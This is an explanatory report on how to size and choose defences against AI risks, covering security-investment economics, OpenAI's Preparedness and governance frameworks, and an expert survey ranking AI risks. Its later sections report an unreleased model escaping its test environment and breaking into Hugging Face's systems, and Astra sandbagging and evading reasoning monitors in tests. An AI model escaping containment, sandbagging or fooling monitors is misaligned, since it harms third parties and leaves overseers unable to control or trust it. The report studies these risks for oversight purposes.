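The standard model of the amount is Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a list of customers. An attack comes with probability t, succeeds with probability v if the company spends nothing extra, and costs the company λ if it succeeds. Gordon and Loeb write L for tλ, so the expected loss without extra spending is vL. Spending an amount z lowers the probability that an attack succeeds from v to S(z, v), which they call the security breach probability function. The company should choose z to maximise

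[v − S(z, v)]L − z,

the reduction in expected loss minus the cost. They assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the dollar before it, so the company should stop when the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

One of the two families of breach function they studied is

S(z, v) = v/(αz + 1)^β,

where α and β measure how well the spending works. In one of their examples L is $400,000, α is 0.00001 and β is 1. If every attack would succeed without extra protection, the best amount to spend is $100,000, which halves the chance of a breach. Another $100,000 would reduce that chance only from a half to a third, preventing about $67,000 of expected loss, so it would not be worth spending. If only half of attacks would succeed to begin with, the best amount falls to about $41,000, and at one in four or below it is zero.

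For this family, the best amount to spend is at most (β/(β + 1))^(β+1) of the expected loss. This limit is 25 per cent when β is 1 and about 30 per cent when β is 2, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37 per cent, as β grows. Gordon and Loeb proved the same 37 per cent limit for their other family, S(z, v) = v^(αz+1). In many cases the best amount is far below the limit.

In that other family, very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. With the same values of L and α, the company should spend money only if between roughly 10 and 70 per cent of attacks would succeed without the spending. Spending on advance defence should likewise depend on how much risk it removes, and the weakest system is not always the best place to spend. Money spent on a thirty-year-old controller that nobody can patch may remove very little risk, and the city may do better to train staff to run the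 pumps by hand.

Several of the model's assumptions fail for the AI risks that worry people most. Gordon and Loeb assume that even a small expenditure reduces risk a little, but a half-built vaccine factory makes no vaccine. They also assume a company that is *risk-neutral*, meaning it cares only about the average outcome and would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion as readily as a certain loss of $1 million. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic for catastrophic losses, and say they did not intend the model for such losses or for national and public assets. A risk-averse planner should spend more, by an amount that depends on the degree of risk aversion.

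In the most extreme cases, the answer depends almost entirely on those attitudes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers whether a society should develop AI that would speed up economic growth to 30 per cent a year but might cause human extinction at the moment it takes over. A society that is moderately averse to risk and discounts future benefits at 3 per cent a year should go ahead only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28 per cent. This threshold depends on the chosen discount rate and degree of risk aversion, which no measurement of AI can settle.

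Losses that fall on other people are easier to add to the model. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), Gordon and other colleagues did this in 2015 and found that counting such losses raises the best amount to spend on security by at most 37 per cent of the losses' expected value. Suppose a hospital expects to lose £1 million to ransomware, while its patients and the neighbouring hospitals expect to lose £9 million. If only the hospital's own losses count, it should spend at most about £370,000. If everyone's losses count, the maximum is about £3.7 million, but the hospital has little reason of its own to spend the difference.

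Gordon and Loeb also hold the probability of an attack fixed, so attackers in their model don't respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and benefits. The defender may then do best to spend as much as the whole potential loss, and the Gordon and Loeb figure is too low in a wide range of cases.

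Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, show how this works for a company defending an AI system. The company first pays for testing and repair, and the attacker then decides how hard to look for a flaw. Multiply the rate at which the company finds flaws by the rate at which it repairs a system that somebody has broken into, and call the product q. If q reaches a threshold θ, the attacker does best to give up. Below the threshold, the chance of a successful attack is

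1 − √(q/θ).

The threshold θ is higher when an attack is worth more to the attacker, and lower when searching for flaws costs more. If a company's defences are just good enough to deter attackers and a new AI tool halves the cost of searching, θ doubles and the chance of a successful attack rises from zero to about 29 per cent, even though the company's defences haven't changed. To restore deterrence, the company has to double the speed of either discovery or repair, or increase both by about 41 per cent. Majumdar and Chavan add that when deterrence would cost more than the losses it prevents, the company should tolerate some successful attacks.

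### Whether to wait

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a company decides once how much to spend, but a planner can often wait a year and decide with better information. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the model to several periods and finds that the prospect of a technological shift could lower the best level of spending.

The classic analysis of waiting is Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government can develop a wilderness now, or preserve it, learn how much people value it, and decide later. Because development cannot be undone, a planner who ignores the prospect of learning more undervalues preservation. Economists call the value this planner overlooks *option value* (or "quasi-option value", to distinguish it from a related idea about risk aversion).

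The same reasoning applies to a defence whose cost nobody can recover. Suppose the defence costs 40, the threat has an even chance of being real, and the defence prevents a loss of 100 if it is. Building now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10 on average. If the planner can instead wait a year, learn for certain whether the threat is real, and still build in time, waiting is worth 0.5 × (100 − 40) = 30 on average. The option to wait is therefore worth 20, because half the time it saves the 40 that a useless defence would cost.

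Now suppose the defence takes so long to build that starting a year later would make it too late to help against the attack. Waiting is then worth nothing, and the planner should start now. If a late start would lose only part of the benefit, waiting is better when the delayed defence would still prevent more than 60 of the 100, and not otherwise.

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, studied cases in which failing to act is the irreversible choice. In their example, trout may never return to a lake polluted past some level, even if the pollution stops, because another species has taken their place. Fisher and Hanemann call a period *critical* if a planner who does not act in it expects that acting later could never be worthwhile. In a critical period, the prospect of better information strengthens the case for acting, because information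 that arrives too late to act on is useless. If the irreversible damage sets in only after a delay, that prospect can either strengthen or weaken the case. For a defence that has to be complete before it protects anyone, the critical period comes when the time left has shrunk to build time plus rollout time. Waiting for more evidence is reasonable only before then.

A government that has stopped pollution of the lake can allow it again, but money spent on an AI defence against a threat that never comes is gone. With an AI defence, building and waiting are both partly irreversible, which is a reason to build in stages. In the example above, suppose the planner can spend 10 this year on design and testing, then the remaining 30 only if the threat proves real, without losing any time. The staged plan is worth 0.5 × (100 − 30) − 10 = 25, much better than paying for everything now. Fisher and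 Hanemann also note that the case for acting is stronger if acting itself produces information. For example, a trial at ten water utilities would show what slows installation, which nobody learns by waiting.

Another reason to wait is that better AI models may reduce the effort needed to build defences. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this choice for AI safety research. Postponing the research is worthwhile only if stronger models would make it more productive, the early results would have gone out of date anyway, and the gain outweighs the danger people face in the meantime. By that test, a filter tuned to the weaknesses of this year's models could wait, but there is little reason to delay offline backups, which will be as useful in three years as they are now.

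### Which risk to prepare for

Suppose a fund can afford only one of three equally expensive programmes: a defence against AI-assisted cyberattacks, a defence against AI-assisted biological attacks, or a general capacity to respond to emergencies. The table gives invented losses under each programme if a cyberattack, a biological attack or some other threat occurs. The figure in brackets is the *regret*, the extra loss compared with the best programme for that threat.

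| Programme | Cyber threat | Biological threat | Other threat | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-specific defence | 20 (0) | 100 (70) | 60 (30) | 70 |
| Biological-specific defence | 80 (60) | 30 (0) | 60 (30) | 60 |
| General response capacity | 50 (30) | 65 (35) | 30 (0) | 35 |

A planner who follows the *minimax regret* rule picks the programme with the smallest maximum regret. Here that is the general capacity, even though it is not the best programme for either of the two threats the planner can name.

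A planner who has probabilities can compare expected losses instead. If p is the probability that the threat is a cyber threat, and the other two threats are equally likely, the expected losses are 80 − 60p for the cyber defence, 45 + 35p for the biological defence and 47.5 + 2.5p for the general capacity. The cyber defence is best if p is above 52 per cent, the biological defence is best if p is below about 8 per cent, and the general capacity is best in between.

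Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners of power supplies and flood defences like minimax regret. The method needs no probabilities, and a public body can apply it mechanically, which helps protect the body from accusations of favouritism. It also prevents a disaster that is equally bad whatever the planner does from dominating the decision, as such a disaster would if the planner minimised the worst possible loss.

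But Anderson and Zachary argue that planners who use the rule often just replace arbitrary probabilities with an arbitrary list of scenarios. If the table gains a column for a severe cyberattack that causes three times the losses of the ordinary one (60, 240 and 150), the maximum regrets become 70, 180 and 90, and the planner now has to choose the cyber defence. The list of scenarios in effect determines the decision, and it makes no difference whether the severe attack has a one-in-three or a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

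Adding a programme that the planner rejects can also change which one the planner chooses. In the original example with three threats, a fourth programme could spend the whole budget on one biological countermeasure, leaving losses of 120, 2 and 90. Its maximum regret is 100, so the planner rejects it. But its low loss against a biological threat raises the maximum regret of the general capacity to 63, while that of the ordinary biological defence stays at 60. The planner therefore switches from the general capacity to the biological defence. Anderson and Zachary point out that firms bidding for public projects could exploit this. For example, a laboratory could submit an extravagant proposal to help its modest one.

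People who argue for early preparation often reason about regret informally. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a common argument that governments should plan for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) to arrive soon, because preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. The report says the argument has merit but, taken to extremes, can justify almost any spending, since one can defend every extra precaution by mentioning a catastrophe. It recommends looking for measures, such as testing facilities and trained staff, that do reasonably well in several plausible futures.

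### Attackers who change targets

The table assumes that the threat does not respond to defences, but a human attacker can see what the defender has built and choose a different target. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models this situation. A defender divides resources among several targets without knowing how much the attacker values each one. The attacker sees the allocation and picks the target with the highest expected gain, which is the target's value to the attacker multiplied by the chance of success.

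Strengthening one defence can increase expected losses if it diverts an attacker to a more damaging target. In an invented example, an attacker would gain 10 by disrupting a city's water supply and 6 by blacking out its grid. Attacks on the water system succeed 40 per cent of the time and attacks on the grid 50 per cent, so the attacker expects to gain 4 from the water system and 3 from the grid, and chooses the water system. The city would lose 40 if that attack succeeded, so its expected loss is 16. The city then spends money on improving the water system until only 20 per cent of attacks succeed. The attacker now expects to gain only 2 from attacking it and switches to the grid, where a successful attack would lose the city 100. The city's expected loss rises from 16 to 50.

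A real defender knows only the probabilities of what the attacker wants, so protecting one target makes attacks on the others more likely, but not certain. Even so, Bier and her co-authors found that it is sometimes best to leave a target undefended, or not to strengthen it even when doing so would cost nothing. Bier's earlier non-technical account (2005) applied this to American counterterrorism grants, which guaranteed every state 0.75 per cent of the money whatever its risk. A separate programme for the most endangered cities grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. Spreading money this way leaves less for the most likely targets and may even push attackers towards more valuable ones.

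Deflection can also change the choice in the table. If the cyber threat has a probability of 60 per cent and the other two have 20 per cent each, the expected loss is 44 with the cyber defence and 49 with the general capacity. But if building the cyber defence makes some attackers turn to biology, so that the probabilities become 40 per cent for cyber, 40 for biology and 20 for the third threat, the expected loss with the cyber defence rises to 60 and the general capacity is better. This much switching between hacking and biology is unlikely, because few groups have both sets of skills. Attackers can switch much more easily from one hospital to another, or from one brand of control software to another.

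Hospitals that decide separately have no reason to count the risk they shift to each other, so they may spend too much on measures that only divert attackers to other hospitals. With computer viruses, one organisation's security also protects those it exchanges data with, so each is tempted to rely on the others' spending and may spend too little. Cybersecurity has both effects, which call for opposite policies.

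Bier advises against defending targets individually when there are very many similar ones. If there are N of them, each has a 1/N chance of being the one attacked, while the cost of defending each stays the same, so past some number defending any one of them is not worth the cost. The defender should then protect a few exceptional targets or make attacks more costly in general. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, analyses such general measures, including border defence and intelligence, which protect every site at once if they work. Fixing a piece of software that thousands of utilities share would similarly protect them all at once.

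However, this advice is risky for AI-assisted attacks because Bier and her co-authors assume that the attacker can strike only once, perhaps because an attack uses up the attacker's resources or gives them away. Somebody running many AI agents might attack hundreds of small water utilities in the same week. Being one small target among thousands would then protect a utility much less than the model implies.

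### The probabilities nobody has

Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple way to find the probability of an attack or the vulnerability of a system. They were writing about ordinary breaches, and companies had already suffered many of those. A planner has no such record for an attack that has never happened, and has to rely on forecasts or expert judgement.

A planner can still use the models to find the probabilities at which the decision would change. In the table, the general capacity is the best choice for any probability of a cyber threat between about 8 and 52 per cent. Two advisers who put the probability at 15 and 45 per cent should therefore recommend funding the same programme, despite their wide disagreement. If they put it at 45 and 60 per cent, their best choices would differ, and it would be worth paying for research to narrow the gap between their estimates.

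These thresholds depend on the other guesses too. If the cyber defence works less well than hoped, so that a cyber threat causes a loss of 35 instead of 20, the threshold rises from 52 to 68 per cent. Engineers can measure part of that loss in advance by attacking a protected test system and seeing what gets through, but they have no comparable way to measure how likely somebody is to attempt a real attack.

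## The criteria AI developers and regulators use to select risks

Developers of the most capable AI models have to choose which risks to prepare for without knowing how likely anyone is to attempt an attack. Some screen risks with pass-or-fail tests instead of estimating probabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy first published in December 2023, contains five such tests. OpenAI based them partly on a similar document from Meta.

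### Five tests

OpenAI prepares in advance for a capability if the risk it creates passes all five tests:

- *Plausible.* Someone can describe a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable.* OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe.* At least one plausible path leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
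- *Net new.* With the tools of about 2021, nobody could bring about the same outcome at the same scale, with the same kind of attacker or for the same cost.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable.* People feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

A capability that meets OpenAI's criteria becomes a *Tracked Category*. OpenAI measures it before each major release and has promised stronger safeguards at set levels of ability, called capability thresholds. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research).

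OpenAI can make a capability a *Research Category* if it does not meet all of the selection criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to study these capabilities and look for ways to measure them. The 2025 list has five: acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming in tests ("sandbagging"), surviving and copying itself, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons.

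A risk passes the plausibility test only if it is roughly what this report calls an identified risk. None of the tests concerns how likely the harm is, or whether a defence against it would be cheap, effective or quick to install. OpenAI uses the tests to choose which capabilities to watch, and leaves the choice of defences for later.

The criteria also allow no trade-offs. A risk that might kill millions fails if nobody can test for it, even when a risk that might kill thousands passes because it has a good benchmark. Nuclear weapons are close to such a case. OpenAI made them a Research Category partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, though it also cites physical barriers such as the difficulty of getting fissile material.

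The fixed date in the net-new test is a good idea, because if OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, a long series of small improvements might never count as new. But another clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the competitor's.

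### A risk that passes and one that fails

One risk is that someone with basic scientific training uses a model to make a known pathogen. This path is plausible, and OpenAI divides it into five stages, from the first idea to the release of the pathogen. An outbreak could kill thousands and might spread before anyone had a vaccine. State laboratories could make pathogens long before 2021, but the risk still counts as net new if a novice could not.

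Measurement is harder because OpenAI cannot ask novices to make a weapon, so it tests whether a model can solve practical laboratory problems that beginners often fail to solve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of four such tests for Astra, released in September 2026. Because Astra refuses some of the questions, OpenAI also calculates an upper limit on the model's ability by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

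| Test | Expert benchmark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Knowledge that comes from hands-on work | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra beats the benchmark on three of the four tests, though on one of them only because of the adjustment for refusals. As a precaution, OpenAI therefore treats it as able to give novices meaningful help, but adds that studies of people working in real laboratories might change this conclusion. So even for a risk that meets all the criteria, "measurable" means that OpenAI has reasonable proxies.

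Political persuasion meets these criteria less well. Suppose a government spends several years using chatbots to make voters in another country distrust their elections. This path to harm is plausible. Researchers can measure how far one conversation shifts a person's opinion, but they can infer little from this about how thousands of conversations would affect a country. Severity is hard to show because the damage to a democracy can't be counted in deaths and has no agreed monetary value. Governments ran influence campaigns online before 2021, so the risk is net new only if AI makes them much cheaper or larger. The harm also builds up slowly, and journalists, courts and voters may be able to correct it.

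OpenAI included persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework but removed it in April 2025. It explained that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, which rest on a specific definition of severe harm, and that many of them need society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

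### Slow, diffuse and hard-to-measure risks

A slow harm can pass the last test only if it is irremediable, which people may not know in advance. Public trust might behave like Fisher and Hanemann's polluted lake, where the damage became permanent past some level. An assessor looking at an influence campaign in its first year would probably judge the harm to trust remediable, and would be right at the time. It would be more useful to ask how long a remedy will remain possible and whether anybody is likely to use it.

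Diffuse harms tend not to meet the severity criterion. If AI-written fraud cost 100 million people $500 each, the total would be $50 billion, well below the threshold of hundreds of billions. OpenAI deliberately set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it has other policies for lesser harms. This is reasonable, because a company that tracked every harm would have less time for risks like pandemics. Testing a model before release is also a poor way to protect an electorate. But because OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, no threshold in it can hold up the release of a model for being too persuasive.

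The measurability test makes the risk of losing control of AI less likely to be selected. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards are hard to measure because a model that does them well will look harmless. OpenAI partly allows for this by requiring that, when a model reaches a threshold in a Tracked Category, its safeguards hold up against any ability it has shown to undermine them. However, OpenAI does not apply the test entirely consistently, since it tracks self-improvement even though it describes the danger as a "hard-to-track" acceleration of AI progress.

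### Risks that the law names

A regulator can simply name the risks that developers have to consider. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, names four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

Developers also have to look for other risks on a similar scale. They cannot use their own criteria to exclude any of the four.

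OpenAI therefore restored manipulation as a risk category in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The category covers influence operations and election interference. OpenAI also kept the Preparedness Framework, so it now has two lists of risks.

| Risk | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
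|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three levels of risk |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Named, but without levels of their own |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Three levels of risk |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Loss of control | Research, under several headings | Three levels, mostly "exploratory" |
| Manipulation | Removed | Named as "exploratory", without levels |

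The governance framework defines severe harm much more broadly than the Preparedness Framework. Its definition includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore count only under the governance framework. The $50 billion of fraud is far above the $1 billion threshold but might still not count, because it comes from millions of separate incidents.

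OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories, but writes that it is still in the early stages of learning to assess manipulation. It expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. This is plausible for influence operations, which often show up as a pattern across many accounts, but monitoring detects a campaign only after it has begun. OpenAI has also not specified how manipulative a model would have to be for the company to hold it back.

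Other developers have chosen different risks. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. In spring 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, but listed cyber operations only as a capability to investigate. These companies were building similar models and reading much of the same research, so their disagreement about manipulation and cyberattacks suggests that such criteria leave a great deal to judgement.

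### The Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI sets two thresholds in each Tracked Category. A model that significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes is *High* and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that creates an unprecedented kind of threat is *Critical* and needs safeguards during development.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks of every level of severity, without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

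In 2025 OpenAI had not specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, but it promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had. It wrote that none of its models was Critical and that it expected to update the framework before one was.

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment during a cyber evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Yet OpenAI had warned in its 2025 framework that a model good at hacking and able to act alone might get past isolation and monitoring. The company had identified the risk and had a defence but had not applied it to every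 run, which shows that the time needed to roll out a defence can be a problem even within one company.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused only the work on the model that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

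OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a wider slowdown. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, though smaller ones continued. It now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its strongest models used tools. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

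OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were good enough to release it. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

### How OpenAI judged that Astra was Critical

Automated tests were of limited help in deciding whether Astra had reached the threshold. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public benchmark for turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that it had memorised some of the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different known flaw that it had memorised.

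OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack real software in a laboratory, supervising it without giving it any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break through a web browser, but the experts later found that this version lacked some of the browser's normal protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found a way to gain greater control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

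Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI had to judge whether a browser, an operating system and these partial successes amount to "many" hardened systems, and it took the cautious view.

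### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

On a strict reading of the 2025 promise, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra on 7 August. By that date, it could no longer rule out that the model was Critical, and it had not published a standard for Critical safeguards. OpenAI could reply that the promise applied only once the company had established that a model was Critical, and that the safeguards were in place by then.

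The strict reading seems closer to the rule's purpose. The framework requires extra safeguards during development even for models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical. In the governance framework, OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. The promise would mean very little on the looser reading, because a company could delay its final verdict until the safeguards were ready.

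The threshold had some effect. After 7 August OpenAI tightened security around Astra and extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use. The threshold is less clearly responsible for the two-week pause in training, which OpenAI attributes to the Hugging Face break-in. A visible accident may therefore have slowed development as much as the rule written in advance.

OpenAI also had almost 16 months to decide what a Critical model would require. It had improved its protections against misuse with each release since February 2026, when it deployed its first model rated High for cybersecurity. But it strengthened much of its internal isolation and monitoring only after the break-in, while the work it wanted to resume was paused.

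The safeguards look substantial. In one set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters have to catch the requests that Astra didn't refuse, about one in twelve. OpenAI also limits Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to approved defenders. This is a form of *differential access*, which means giving defenders earlier or fuller use of a capability than attackers can get. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that involved writing a demonstration attack with ordinary access, and 92 per cent with approved access. Defenders need such demonstrations to find out which flaws are dangerous.

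Monitoring may be less effective than it appears. It relies partly on reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, and Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes. When instructed, Astra could underperform undetected (sandbagging) and could sometimes evade the monitors during sabotage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Even so, OpenAI classed sandbagging and undermining safeguards only as Research Categories in 2025, and they now affect how well it can defend against a risk it tracks.

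OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided that its own safeguards were sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Outside testers contribute evidence but cannot block a release. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

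On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training and release together, which Constantin described as a rewrite. The system card for Astra, which OpenAI last amended on 29 September, still uses the 2025 thresholds. OpenAI announced no new framework on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from research to release.

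The same gap exists for biological weapons, where the 2025 framework also sets a Critical threshold and includes a promise to halt, but specifies no safeguards. OpenAI has more time here, because Astra fell short of the provisional Critical level on all four current tests, which measure skills such as predicting how a change to a protein will affect its function. OpenAI has begun to prepare by developing four detailed scenarios and holding a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, who helped it extend its list of possible safeguards.

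## Expert rankings of AI risks and the record of forecasts

OpenAI consulted 25 specialists about one risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland led the survey.

The researchers used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers in between. In September 2025 each expert rated the risks and could explain their ratings. In October, and again in November, the researchers showed the experts how everyone had rated each risk and why, and let them change their answers. Because nobody knows who wrote which comment, a famous professor's view carries no extra weight. The rounds also clear up disagreements that arise only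 because people read a question differently, but they do not protect against a mistake that most of the experts share.

### Twenty-four risks, two scenarios

The 24 risks come from an earlier MIT project that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published lists. They include discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud, unemployment, environmental harm, cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

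"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm that is harder to count, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because estimates of the current damage from some of these risks already exceeded that amount.

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under *business as usual*, governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no further protections against AI risks. Under *pragmatic mitigations*, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

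For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe under business as usual was 10 per cent or more. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
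| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states releasing unsafe systems because they are racing each other.

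Two risks outside the top five, environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent), also stayed above 10 per cent with pragmatic mitigations. None of the 24 risks fell below 5 per cent.

### What the ranking can and cannot decide

A planner who funds defences against every risk above 10 per cent would need 18 programmes. The ranking is not much help in shortening that list, because the top five risks differ by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and their intervals overlap so much that another group of experts could easily have ordered them differently. The 10 per cent line is also somewhat arbitrary. Saeri and colleagues use it as a reference level and warn that small changes in how they defined catastrophe could move a risk across it.

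The categories also overlap. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. This is one reason not to combine the percentages. The experts never estimated the chance that at least one of the risks would cause a catastrophe. It would be 85 per cent if 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing one, but a single event could account for several of the risks.

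The researchers did not ask which protections would work or what they would cost, which is the biggest gap for anyone choosing a defence. Suppose one programme would cut the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by a twentieth, and an equally expensive one would cut the chance of a catastrophe from false information by a quarter (both effects are invented). The first would remove about 1 percentage point of risk and the second about 3, although false information ranks lower. The chances of catastrophe differ by less than a factor of two among the top five risks, and the effectiveness of defences can easily differ by more than that.

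The second scenario may help fill this gap, but its results have more than one possible explanation. The experts' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe fell by more than half for competitive dynamics, and by a little under half for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. Perhaps the experts think competitive dynamics are easier to restrain. Saeri and colleagues caution, however, that a large fall may also mean that protections are already under way, or that a high estimate has more room to drop.

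### Who answered, and how far they agreed

About 45 per cent of the experts who named their type of employer worked at universities and another 24 per cent at other research organisations. Only nine people worked for leading AI companies and 12 for governments. Nearly four in five of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America. Some experts had put themselves forward. The researchers invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and a fifth of them completed the survey. People who worry about AI may have been keener to take part.

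Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems, 84 rated weapons and cyberattacks, and just 34 rated environmental harm, one of the risks that stayed above 10 per cent with mitigations. Specialists know more about their subject but may also be more alarmed by it.

The experts disagreed most about extreme outcomes, which matter most when choosing which risks to prepare for. Many gave similar estimates of average severity but very different chances of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI. When all 272 experts could pick up to three top concerns from the full list, no more than about 27 per cent chose any one risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, and overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked only twentieth by severity.

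The experts agreed more about who is exposed. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and held AI developers and governments most responsible for protecting them. Among industries, they saw information, finance and national security as most at risk. These answers could help an agency decide whom to protect first, but they are less useful for infrastructure because the survey grouped power and water companies with shops and warehouses.

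### Lists that consider what people can do

Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, started from actions instead of dangers and listed 11 priorities in *What would actually reduce AI risk*. He looked for measures that help, or at least do little harm, whether one wants to pause AI or speed it up. From these he tried to pick the most neglected relative to how much good they could do.

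One of the 11 is protection against engineered pandemics. Todd wants regular genetic sequencing of wastewater to detect new pathogens, large stocks of better protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines. He considers this work "unusually tractable" and much of it neglected. Other items include better security at AI companies, plans for switching off an escaped AI system, and preparations for slowing AI development if governments decide to.

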